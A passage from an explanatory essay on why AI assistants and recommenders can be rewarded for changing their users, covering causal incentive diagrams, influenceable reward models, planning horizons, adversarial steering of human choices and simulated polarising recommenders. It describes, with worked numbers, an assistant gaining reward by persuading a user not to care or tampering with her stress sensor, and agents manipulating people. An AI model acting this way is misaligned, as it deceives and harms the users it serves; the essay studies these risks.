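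They think one other remedy might work. A system can plan as though its present reward function will govern everything it does later, so that it gains nothing by changing the function. Similarly, a recommender could be rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's present interests, instead of the clicks she makes. Everitt and colleagues had suggested this for their own example, where it stops the reward from depending on the user's influenced opinions. But someone would have to build a good enough model and keep it up to date without letting the recommender's influence back in. If a user takes up politics of her own accord and the model still reflects her old interests, the recommender will have no incentive to show her political articles.

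### The diagram for a stress score

A stress score differs from a click because it is supposed to measure how the user feels. Kasirzadeh and Evans come closest to this case in an appendix, where the designers reward something the record leaves out, such as the time a reader spends on an article. Kasirzadeh and Evans add a node for this observation and a second hidden variable for how each reader tends to respond, since two readers with the same record may spend different amounts of time on the same article. Recommendations can also change this second variable.

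They did not draw a diagram for a system rewarded for its user's feelings, so what follows is an inference from the theory. For the office assistant, the path that its designers have in mind is

action → situation → feeling → reading → reward

Three more arrows start at the action. One goes directly to the feeling, one goes to her lasting dispositions, which in turn affect the feeling, and one goes to the reading.

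| What the assistant does | Path from action to reward | Does the path pass through the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a deadline moved | action → situation → feeling → reading → reward | Yes |
| Plays slow music | action → feeling → reading → reward | Yes |
| Makes small remarks for months | action → dispositions → feeling → reading → reward | Yes |
| Gets her to loosen the strap | action → reading → reward | No |

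In the recommender's diagram, some paths to the reward avoid the user's hidden interests, so a designer can at least aim to keep those paths and remove the others. The same rule would backfire for the assistant. Removing every path through the user would rule out moving the deadline as well as the music and the remarks, and the assistant could then earn reward only by interfering with the wristband.

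The company built the assistant to improve how the user feels, and an assistant with no instrumental control incentive on her feeling would be useless for that purpose. The incentive is therefore no cause for alarm in itself, but designers have to examine how each causal path leads from the assistant's actions to her feeling.

They could try protecting only her lasting dispositions. This would leave the assistant free to move deadlines and play music, but would rule out the months of remarks. However, the diagram probably needs an arrow that the table doesn't show, from the situation to her dispositions, because someone whose assistant removes every awkward deadline for a year may become less able to cope with one. With that arrow, even moving a deadline has a causal path that runs through her dispositions. The rule would also forbid good changes, such as helping her to stop dreading a client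 who has always been reasonable.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a way to stop a system from using one part of the world as a means to an end. In its simplest example, a person stands on a path next to a river. An ordinary reward-maximising agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The paper treats the person's position as "delicate". An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way. The paper treats a user's preferences similarly.

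Treating the user's feeling as delicate would go too far, because the assistant would then gain nothing by helping her. Its designers would need to exclude the arrow from the action to the feeling and keep the one from the situation to the feeling, which requires knowing how much of an improvement came by each route. Suppose the assistant obtains an extension and also tells the user that the client sounded relaxed about it, and her score falls from 70 to 45. The extension alone would have lowered it to 52, a drop of 18 points, and the remark alone to 60, a drop of 10. These drops add up to 28 points, but the score fell by only 25, so the two effects overlap and a designer has to decide how to divide the 3-point difference between them. In practice the assistant would observe only the fall from 70 to 45 and would have to estimate the other figures.

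The path through the strap is easier to classify. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the input to the reward function, and give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. One remedy they examine is Hibbard's 2012 proposal to reward a machine according to its model of the world instead of its raw observations. If the assistant's model includes the strap, the assistant can recognise that a lower score no longer means a calmer user. But the remedy works only if the designers can correctly read the user's stress from the model and some observation reveals that stress at least occasionally.

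The assistant may also have its own reason to leave the strap alone. Everitt and colleagues note that a system loses useful information when it corrupts an observation it relies on. If the assistant uses the stress score to decide when to step in, a loose strap makes those decisions worse. This reason no longer applies if the assistant can plan everything from the calendar and the inbox, and the wristband serves only to calculate its reward.

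### A model in which the user changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the changing user into the decision process itself. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has a whole family of them, one for each cognitive state the person could be in. It consists of

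(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

S is the set of states of the outside world, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of cognitive states. T now covers changes in the cognitive state as well as in the world. R_θ is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to a given step. Carroll and colleagues include in θ anything that affects this evaluation, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.

In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently wants never to see them, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would always want to see them. Showing him the theories is therefore bad by his current preferences but good by the ones he would have as a conspiracy theorist.

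The user's mind can be part of the state, as it was when the assistant's task was first described as a Markov decision process, but Carroll and colleagues argue that this does not settle whose evaluation should count. They compare eight objectives, the most obvious of which judges each moment by the person's cognitive state at that moment. Rewarding the assistant from the wristband does much the same by default, because Tuesday's reward comes from the user as she is on Tuesday, including whatever the assistant has done to her by then.

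Carroll and colleagues are less certain about passing moods. Someone who has just had breakfast doesn't want another one, but it seems odd to say that their reward function has changed. Carroll and colleagues think that hunger and similar factors should generally not count as changes to the reward function. But the methods engineers use to learn people's preferences also pick up moods and biases, so they let the modeller decide what θ contains.

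The definition of an influence incentive that applied earlier to the three uses of a reading comes from this paper. It has three steps. Let π_noop be a policy that always does nothing, and consider the sequence of cognitive states (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …) that a person goes through. The natural evolution is the probability distribution over such sequences under π_noop. A policy π influences the person if

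P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if this holds for every policy that is optimal for it.

For the assistant, the result depends heavily on what θ includes. If θ includes how tense the user is this afternoon, moving her deadline influences her because it leaves her calmer than she would have been. Almost any useful assistant then has an influence incentive. If θ includes only her lasting dispositions, moving one deadline probably doesn't count as influence, but months of remarks do. Loosening the strap doesn't change θ in either case, provided she doesn't mind. Designers who use this definition still need to tell the paths apart, and they must also state which part of the user they want to watch.

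### How the two definitions differ

Carroll and colleagues describe their definition as broader than the ones based on diagrams, mainly because it includes side effects. They imagine an objective that rewards a system only for behaving as randomly as possible. Nothing about the user affects this reward, so no causal path to it runs through her, and the system has no instrumental control incentive. But random behaviour may still change her, and if it does, every optimal policy influences her. Similarly, an office assistant might be rewarded for each meeting it books into an empty slot. A full calendar could exhaust its user without reducing the assistant's reward. By the graphical definition, the assistant has no incentive to exhaust her, but by Carroll and colleagues' definition, its objective creates an influence incentive.

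They chose the broader definition because much work on this problem tries to hide the path through the user from the system, in the hope that accidental effects will be milder than deliberate ones. They doubt that this holds in many real settings, and cite a simulated recommender from the paper on path-specific objectives. A user is just as tired if the system exhausts her by accident, but a system that gains nothing by exhausting her has no reason to get better at it.

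But the graphical definition also covers some cases that Carroll and colleagues' does not. Suppose the user is calm and any message from the assistant would annoy her. The best policy is to stay silent, which is also what π_noop does, so there is no influence incentive. There is still an instrumental control incentive on her feeling, because speaking would change her reward-relevant state. So neither definition contains the other. A designer should use the graphical definition to find out whether a system's success depends on the user's state, and Carroll and colleagues' to find out whether the user will end up different.

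Neither gives the direction of a change, so Carroll and colleagues add a rough definition of influence towards a particular cognitive state. It applies when that state is the person's most likely one at the end under any optimal policy, but not if the system does nothing. An assistant could raise the chance that its user becomes indifferent to deadlines from 5 to 40 percent and still not meet this condition, if she is more likely to keep caring about them.

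### What counts as doing nothing

Influence in this sense is always relative to π_noop, and Carroll and colleagues admit that this policy can be hard to define in practice, because a recommender has to show something. In their clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranks content by its users' votes would probably show news by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, showing news would count as influence.

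For the assistant, too, doing nothing could mean that the company never sold it to this user, that she has it but it stays silent, or that it keeps doing what last year's version did. These baselines can give very different results. If she has relied on it for a year to keep her calendar in order, its silence would leave her with missed meetings and a good deal of stress, so ordinary competent service would count as a large influence on her mood by comparison. The same service might also have made her more dependent than she would have been if she had never had the assistant.

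The natural evolution may also be bad for the user. Someone with too many deadlines may burn out without help, and an assistant that prevents this has by definition influenced her. Carroll and colleagues use the natural evolution as a reference point, without claiming that it is best, and advise more caution about influence in settings where nobody can say what inaction would be.

The inequality in their definition has no threshold either. If a cheerful notification makes the user's mood even slightly different from what it would have been, the assistant has influenced her. A designer would need to add a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, and to estimate both. A company could estimate them by withholding the assistant from a random sample of willing customers and comparing them with the rest after six months. This would show the average difference between the groups, but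 not the assistant's effect on any one person. The company would also need to measure customers' attitudes to work with something other than the wristband.

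## When changing the user earns more than changing the situation

A causal diagram can't show whether the office assistant would gain more by changing its user than by getting a deadline moved, so the example below uses invented numbers that are simple enough to check by hand.

### One deadline, three responses

Every hour the assistant measures its user's stress on a scale from 0 to 10, and its reward is 10 minus the reading. A deadline she can't comfortably meet keeps her stress at 7. The assistant can respond in one of three ways, and for simplicity we assume it doesn't switch after choosing one.

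The AI system can ask the client for an extension. The client takes two hours to answer, and then the user's stress falls to 3. The system can also soothe her with music and breathing exercises, which keep her stress at 4 while they last. Or it can talk her out of caring about deadlines, which takes four hours. Her stress is at 5 during that time and then falls to 1.

| Response | Stress | Total reward over H hours |
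|---|---|---|
| Fix the deadline | 7 for two hours, then 3 | 7H − 8 (H at least 2) |
| Soothe | 4 throughout | 6H |
| Persuade her not to care | 5 for four hours, then 1 | 9H − 16 (H at least 4) |

For example, fixing earns 3 points an hour for two hours and 7 points an hour for H − 2 hours, for a total of 7H − 8 points.

Over five hours, soothing earns 30 points, persuasion 29 and fixing 27. Over six hours, persuasion earns 38, soothing 36 and fixing 34. So soothing earns the most up to five hours, and persuasion does from six hours on. If the assistant could not persuade her, fixing would tie with soothing at eight hours and earn more beyond that. Fixing ties with persuasion at four hours, with 20 points each, then falls behind by 2 points an hour. The user would presumably want the assistant to fix the problem by moving the deadline, but that is not its highest-earning choice over any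 horizon.

Persuasion earns more because it also removes two points of ordinary stress that no extension could remove. If the extension had lowered her stress to 1 as well, fixing the situation would have earned 9H − 12 and stayed 4 points ahead of persuasion from the fourth hour on.

Replacing the cut-off with a discount factor gives much the same result. If the rewards continue indefinitely, persuasion earns more than soothing once γ exceeds about 0.71, and fixing earns less than persuasion at every value of γ.

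So far, leaving the deadline in place has had no consequences. Suppose it passes at hour 20, and a user who still cares spends the next ten hours at stress 10, which earns the assistant nothing. Over 40 hours, soothing now earns 20 × 6 + 10 × 0 + 10 × 6 = 180 points, and fixing earns 272. Persuasion earns 344, because the missed deadline doesn't bother the persuaded user and her reading stays at 1. Her work is as late as the soothed user's, and the client is presumably as annoyed.

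A longer horizon therefore makes soothing less attractive, since the user's distress shows up in the reading. It doesn't make persuasion less attractive, because persuasion has removed the reaction that would have registered the harm. This holds even if she doesn't become perfectly indifferent. If she spent the ten hours after the missed deadline at stress 8, persuasion would still score higher, by 274 points to 272.

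Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case. A woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Engineers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that calming her worries about her health works better than nagging her about her diet. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it.

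### What changes as the horizon grows

Researchers had given conflicting advice about how far ahead AI systems should plan. Some recommended short horizons to remove the incentive to influence people. Others had examples in which a system that plans only one step ahead still influences people, or in which a longer horizon removes the incentive. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects, any of which may apply to a given kind of influence.

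One effect of lengthening training runs is to make slower kinds of influence possible, while the faster ones remain available. If influencing a user takes N steps, a system whose training runs are shorter than that can't finish doing it. For example, an assistant that starts afresh every three hours never finishes persuading someone when that takes four hours, so it can't learn what reward it would have earned.

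With a longer horizon, influencing the user can also earn more overall even if it earns less at first. In the example with Bob and the conspiracy theories, leaving him alone earns 10 points a step. Showing him the theories earns −100 the first time and +100 at every later step, once they have won him over. Over two steps, influencing him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and for any longer horizon the best policy is to show him the theories at every step.

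One might object that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should be more negative the more years he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that the original Bob would then be setting his score to outweigh the later Bob's, and the later Bob could raise his own score in return, and so on without end. They also note that adding the scores assumes both Bobs use the same scale, which philosophers dispute.

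A wristband measures the user's stress on the same scale before and after the change, and her present objections have very little effect on the reward. She might be appalled at the idea of no longer caring about her work, but this would reduce the assistant's reward only by as much as it raised her stress during the four hours of persuasion, and the scale stops at 10. Even if her stress stayed at 10 for all four hours, persuasion would earn 324 points over the 40 hours, compared with 272 for fixing the situation.

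The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a short horizon can exclude later losses in reward caused by influencing the user. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait. A misleading headline gets more clicks now, but the user becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and clicks less from then on. A recommender optimized only for the next click shows clickbait every time, while one optimized over a longer horizon shows ordinary news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and the paper reports that its test succeeded.

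A longer horizon discourages clickbait because users who lose trust later click less. It helps only with harm that eventually lowers the reward, which includes harm from soothing users but not from persuading them.

The best policy also depends on what "horizon" means. If it is the length of the whole interaction, the best policy in the clickbait example is to show ordinary news until the last step and then show clickbait, because no later steps remain for lost trust to affect. If it is how far ahead the system looks from its current step, the last step never arrives, and a system that looks far enough ahead never shows clickbait.

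Suppose the office assistant looks five hours ahead and reconsiders every hour. For the first 16 hours, soothing the user looks best each time. After that, the missed deadline falls within the five hours, over which soothing would earn 24 points, fixing 27 and persuasion 29. The assistant therefore starts talking her out of caring just as the deadline approaches.

An incentive can even appear and disappear again as the horizon grows. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influence costs 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, a point less every time. It pays for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and for no others. A novelty that wears off might have roughly this pattern. (They also construct a case in which the best policy switches with every step added to the horizon, though they don't expect anyone to meet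 it in practice.)

Changing the horizon may just replace one kind of influence with another, because different kinds are rewarded at different horizons. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender whose designers lengthen its horizon to get rid of clickbait. With the longer horizon, it can learn to addict users, because addicted users click more. Similarly, lengthening the office assistant's horizon from five hours to forty replaces soothing with persuasion.

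### When a long enough horizon always favours influence

Carroll and colleagues also proved a theorem about long horizons. It covers objectives that score each step by the person's cognitive state at that step, which is roughly what a wristband does. It makes several assumptions about the setting:

- The number of possible situations is finite, and chance plays no part in what happens.
- The person has only two possible cognitive states, the original one and a changed one.
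- The change happens only if the system takes a particular action in a particular situation, and the system is able to get into that situation.
- Once the person has changed, they cannot change back.

The theorem compares two long-run averages of reward per step. One is the best average the system can get without ever changing the person. The other is an average it can get after the change, as the changed person scores things. If

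average after the change − best average without it > ε

for some positive number ε, then every optimal policy changes the person, provided the horizon is long enough.

The system takes the initial loss from changing the user only once but gains the difference in average reward at every later step, so over a long enough horizon the gains outweigh any initial loss. In the office example, persuasion averages 9 points an hour and the alternative averages 7. Persuasion loses 16 points at the start, compared with 8 for the alternative, and its advantage of 2 points an hour makes up the difference in four hours. If the advantage were a hundredth of a point an hour, this would take 800 hours, and the theorem would still apply. The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, so a designer can't use it alone to determine whether a horizon of a week is safe.

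Influencing the user does not always earn the higher average score. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be miserable as one. An assistant that scores each moment by how he feels at the time does best by leaving him in his present job.

Changing the user earns more reward when the new preferences are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues show this with a version of the video game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot make onion soup together. The player can put onions in the pot or carry finished soups to the counter, and comes to like whichever job they do more of. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who likes handling onions has three enjoyable moments per soup, while one who likes serving has only one. A robot rewarded for the player's enjoyment therefore gains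 by blocking the plates, without saying anything, until the player switches to onions and comes to like that job instead.

### Cost, reach and durability

The office totals depend heavily on what the assistant can do. If it had the authority to move the deadline itself, without waiting two hours for the client, fixing would earn 7 points an hour from the start. Fixing would then earn more than soothing at every horizon, and more than persuasion at every horizon below eight hours. Without access to the user's mail, the assistant could only soothe or persuade. If a company restricts its assistant to conversation, perhaps out of caution, the assistant can earn points only by changing the user.

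The theorem assumes a permanent change, but a temporary change can also earn more than fixing the situation if the assistant can repeat it. Suppose the user starts caring again after a while, and the assistant has to spend another four hours talking her out of it while her stress is at 5. If each cycle of persuasion and indifference lasts eight hours, persuasion averages 7 points an hour, the same as the extension in the long run. If each cycle lasts 16 hours, persuasion averages 8. Persuasion therefore earns more than the extension if the indifference lasts more than four hours at a time.

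It also matters when the persuasion wears off. If she went back to caring just as the deadline passed, she would spend ten hours at stress 10. Even if she then became indifferent again for the last ten hours, persuasion would earn 254 points over the 40 hours, and fixing would earn 272. An assistant that plans well would presumably persuade her again around hour 16.

A language model can, on instruction, do some of the persuasion that used to need a skilled person. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with an AI agent. Some participants dealt with purchases and others with emotional problems such as conflicts. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, which for the emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. One agent had instructions to serve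 the user, another had a hidden aim, and a third had a hidden aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases after talking to the agent with only a hidden aim, compared with 12.8 percent after talking to the neutral one. Giving the agent a list of tactics as well made no difference, with people switching in 41.5 percent of cases. In the financial problems, people switched in about 60 percent of cases with the two manipulative agents, compared with 28 or 36 percent with the neutral agent (the paper gives both figures). Few people seem to have noticed the manipulation. In the emotional problems, 86 percent found the agent with only a hidden aim helpful, compared with 87 percent for the neutral one.

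Nobody had trained these agents to manipulate, but they could already do it when Sabour and colleagues gave them a goal. An assistant built on a language model would therefore only need to learn that persuasion is rewarded, not how to persuade. But the decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers had screened out vulnerable people. They also compared people's ratings of the options just before and just after the conversation, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether the effects last, which the case for persuasion largely depends on.

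### Whether training finds the profitable sequence

The office assistant may never discover persuasion, even if it is the best policy. Suppose persuasion takes four particular remarks, one an hour, and the assistant starts by choosing at random among ten kinds of action. It will make the right four remarks in a row once in 10,000 attempts. Incomplete attempts earn less than soothing would, since one that stops after three hours has earned 15 points and soothing would have earned 18. Training that reinforces whatever has just earned more points will steer the assistant towards soothing.

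A company that trains one policy on 10,000 users at once would get about one complete sequence every four hours, though other influences on the readings could still hide the success.

One way round this problem is to train the system on a model of people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, wanted to train AI systems, which they call adversaries, to steer people's choices. Training them directly on people would have taken far too many trials. So they first collected records of people doing a task in the ordinary way, and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far. Then they trained the adversary against this network by reinforcement learning, for hundreds of thousands of steps. They used only the finished adversary on real people, whom they recruited online.

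In their first experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiley face told them when they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task. The 157 people who played against the adversary picked the target 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent one might expect from equal rewards.

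It did this mainly by timing the rewards. It put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square. Once someone had settled on the target, it rewarded them only now and then, saving rewards for when they started choosing the other square.

In another task, people had to press the space bar when they saw one shape and not press it when they saw a rarer one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it received no information about each person's responses. It still raised the average number of errors over 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7.

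The third experiment resembles the persuasion example most closely, because the adversary had to give something up early to gain later. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary chose what share of the tripled amount to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It repaid generously in the early rounds, especially to people who had invested little, then cut its repayments sharply and paid back nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Because the method works for whatever goal the designers choose, they could also train a second adversary to make the two players' earnings equal. Among 155 people, it left a smaller gap than either the first adversary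 or the random trustee.

These experiments show that a learning system can find a sequence of actions that increases its total reward, even if the early actions reduce it, without experimenting on people first. A company with years of wristband readings and messages would have the data to try the same approach. But its model of those people has to be accurate. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), which introduced the task with the two squares, estimated the effect of a reward schedule fixed in advance. In simulations, the best schedule for a given model of the chooser produced the target choice 64 percent of the time. A schedule built on a wrong model produced it 53 percent of the time, slightly less often than one based on general psychological principles, at 55 percent. Dezfouli and colleagues found a similar drop. An adversary trained against a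 standard learning algorithm steered that algorithm to the target 73 percent of the time, but steered their model of people there only 58 percent of the time.

A model also predicts poorly in circumstances its data don't cover. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary may push people into situations that never arose in the recordings. This could be a real obstacle for the office assistant. If none of the users in the company's records had ever been talked out of caring about deadlines, a model built from those records would have little basis for predicting that such a person would be at stress 1. If a few had stopped caring because of a friend or burnout, the model might have enough data to predict it.

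*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) describes a competition in which researchers submitted algorithms to bias people's choices between two options, again with 25 rewards on each. The organisers tested the algorithms on a larger sample of 3,521 people, each of whom made 100 choices against one algorithm. One entry rewarded people for choosing the target option at regular, slowly lengthening intervals, and broke off the pattern whenever they chose the other option. This algorithm relied on people's liking for patterns, so its designers did not need it to discover a strategy by trial and error.

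In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) fitted neural networks with only four internal units to people's choices in two tasks, one a choice between two options and the other a test of holding back a response. Networks this small let researchers see what changes when an adversary is steering people toward a target option. In the two-option task, people's response to being rewarded stayed about the same, but their response to going unrewarded shifted. The log-odds at which the fitted model settles after unrewarded choices of the target option moved from −0.24 to 1.11, roughly a rise from choosing it 44 percent of the time to 75 percent. The adversary had, in effect, made people more tolerant of going unrewarded when they chose its target.

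People also varied widely in how far an adversary could move them. George and colleagues classed 36 percent as resistant and could partly predict each person's susceptibility from their earlier behaviour (correlation −0.60). An assistant that serves many users could therefore earn the most reward by fixing deadlines for some and trying to change the attitudes of the rest.

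## What recommender systems learn to do to their users

A recommender that serves many people can learn to change only the users who will click more as a result. Researchers have trained a recommender to do this in a simulation, where they decide how users react and can inspect every choice the system makes. On a real platform, outside researchers can usually observe only which posts people see and what they feel or believe afterwards.

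### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small news site with five simulated users. The recommender made 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. Each user consisted of three click probabilities, one for each source.

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
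|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The recommender had no access to these numbers. Its only input was how many articles it had shown from each source and how many of them the user had clicked.

The simulation changed users only when they received articles from the opposing side. Each time a left-wing user received a right-wing article, it multiplied their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averaged more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Left-wing articles changed right-wing users' probability of clicking on right-wing articles in the same way, and nothing changed the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and others, who found that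 seeing a lot of content from the other side can make people more polarised.

To see how this could increase total clicks, suppose the factor is always 1.1 (an invented figure). If the recommender shows the strong-left user 22 left-wing articles, it can expect 22 × 0.4 = 8.8 clicks. If it shows seven right-wing articles first and then 15 left-wing ones, it can expect only 0.7 clicks from the first seven. But the user then clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.75, so the other 15 bring in about 11.3 clicks, for a total of about 12.

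Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward from each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step. Platforms prefer a version based on neural networks, but Kasirzadeh and Evans used the simple form because it provably converges on the best policy. A neural network might have settled on a harmless policy only because it failed to find one with a higher reward.

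With the two left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of its recommendations on centrist and left-wing articles, which let it infer the user's type from the clicks. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked, and in the second half mainly left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with the right-wing users. If articles had no effect on users' interests, showing opposing articles in the second quarter would only have lost clicks, so this policy exploits user tampering.

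The centrist user mostly received articles that centrists already liked. The recommender had evidently learned which users it could change, rather than just pushing everyone to one side. It also used the same strategy on users who were not part of its training, such as one who clicked on left-wing articles 50% of the time and on other articles 5% of the time.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with a simple rule that makes ten random recommendations and then always uses the source with the highest click rate so far. The rule earned about as much. They find this worrying because training kept producing the polarising policy even though a safer one would have done almost as well. But the simple rule polarises people too. About three of its ten random articles come from the opposing source, and with the invented factor of 1.1 these would raise the strong-left user's probability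 from 0.4 to 0.53. The rule's total therefore doesn't show how much a recommender could earn without changing its users.

### Incentives that depend on the training method

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training a recommender only on the next click is enough to keep it from learning to change its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender could cause one by changing what its users like, or by changing who its users are, for example by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict.

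Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's performance, and hidden if the training method would not lead the system to that behaviour. They tested for hidden incentives with a very small game in which a player's points depend on its current move and its previous one.

| Previous move | Points for defecting now | Points for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
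| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round, but cooperating adds a whole point to the next round. A learner with a discount factor of zero, which counts only the present reward, should therefore defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to give up reward now for a later gain, as a recommender does when it gives up clicks to change a user.

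An ordinary learning algorithm defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts every learner's settings, such as how fast it learns. With this added, the learners often cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals. Each still learned only from the present reward, but those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores at selection, so the procedure copied them.

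Q-learning sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, even with a discount factor of zero. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the learner's tendency to repeat its last move. Most of the rewards it receives are therefore for cooperating after cooperating (0) or defecting after defecting (−0.5), so cooperating can look as good as defecting.

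A remedy called context swapping moves the learners between copies of the game after every step, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner comes next. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, though in one arrangement, with ten learners and selection after every step, the learners still cooperated up to a fifth of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Its users became more interested in a topic whenever an article about it appeared at the top of the page. They came back more often if they liked the top article and less often if they didn't. The recommender had to predict which article a user would click. Over 20 runs, population-based training made its predictions more accurate, but the training also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps,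 usually only one type of user was left.

Context swapping did not work well on the news site, despite its success in the small game. Population-based training made recommenders change their users more than ordinary training did, but only if they predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly. It made less accurate recommenders change their users less. A company that tested an early, less accurate version of its system could therefore find no problem, then encounter one after improving it.

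### Estimating the change in advance

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted companies to be able to predict such changes before releasing a recommender. In their simulation, a user's preference is an angle on a circle, and engagement is highest when an item points in the same direction. Users gradually adopt preferences that suit what they expect to see, while giving some weight to their current preferences. Their preferences start near 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly when their preferences are around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there.

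A recommender trained over a long horizon drove users away from their starting point and gathered them in one region of the circle. One trained only on the next step did the same, but less strongly.

The proposed method starts with records of how users responded to earlier recommenders. A neural network learns from these records to predict each user's next choice, and infers from those choices how the user's preferences change. The company can then use the network to simulate how users would respond to a new recommender, and compare their resulting preferences with the ones they started with and the ones they would have developed under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues call the change under random recommendations "natural" because it is the closest they can get to the change without a recommender.

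They also trained recommenders with a penalty for moving users away from these reference points. The table gives total engagement per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories. The first column of figures scores the chosen items by the user's preferences at the time, and the next two score the same items by the reference preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
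|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its items were worth nothing by the standards users started with. With the penalty, the items were worth 6.21 by those standards, and engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but it is 30 percent, and a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree. The rise in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum.

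These results rely on knowing exactly how the simulated users change, and no company knows that about its real users. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained two more recommenders entirely on the neural network's imitation of the users. With the penalty, the true sum was 15.52 and the network's estimate was 15.15. Without the penalty, the true sum was 3.36 and the estimate was 7.17. The estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly, so a company could have used them to choose between the two. But the estimate for the harmful recommender was more than twice the true sum, so a company that approved anything above a fixed score might have approved it.

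### Users who were built to be changed

In all three simulations, the researchers designed users whom a recommender could change to increase its reward. The results might therefore only reflect that design choice.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say they wanted a setting for testing whether a learner would exploit polarisation, and were not trying to reproduce polarisation in detail. Krueger and colleagues stress that they designed the users of their news site to change, and that their finding concerns how much the training method adds to that change. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a set-up in which a long-horizon recommender would act on the incentive to change users, and note that real settings may differ.

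Nobody programmed the simulated recommender to annoy left-wing users with right-wing articles, and it might have failed to find a strategy that loses clicks for several steps before it gains any. The simulations show that standard methods can find such strategies when they increase total clicks, but they provide no evidence that changing real users would increase total clicks.

The assumption that opposing articles polarise people is disputed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment by Levy in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other side. Their hostility towards the other party fell by about one point on a 100-point scale. Hostility is not the same as a tendency to click on one's own side's articles, so this does not directly refute the simulation. But if opposing articles made people more moderate, and moderate people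 clicked less, the same learning method would instead learn to keep those articles away from them.

### Facebook's weights for emoji reactions

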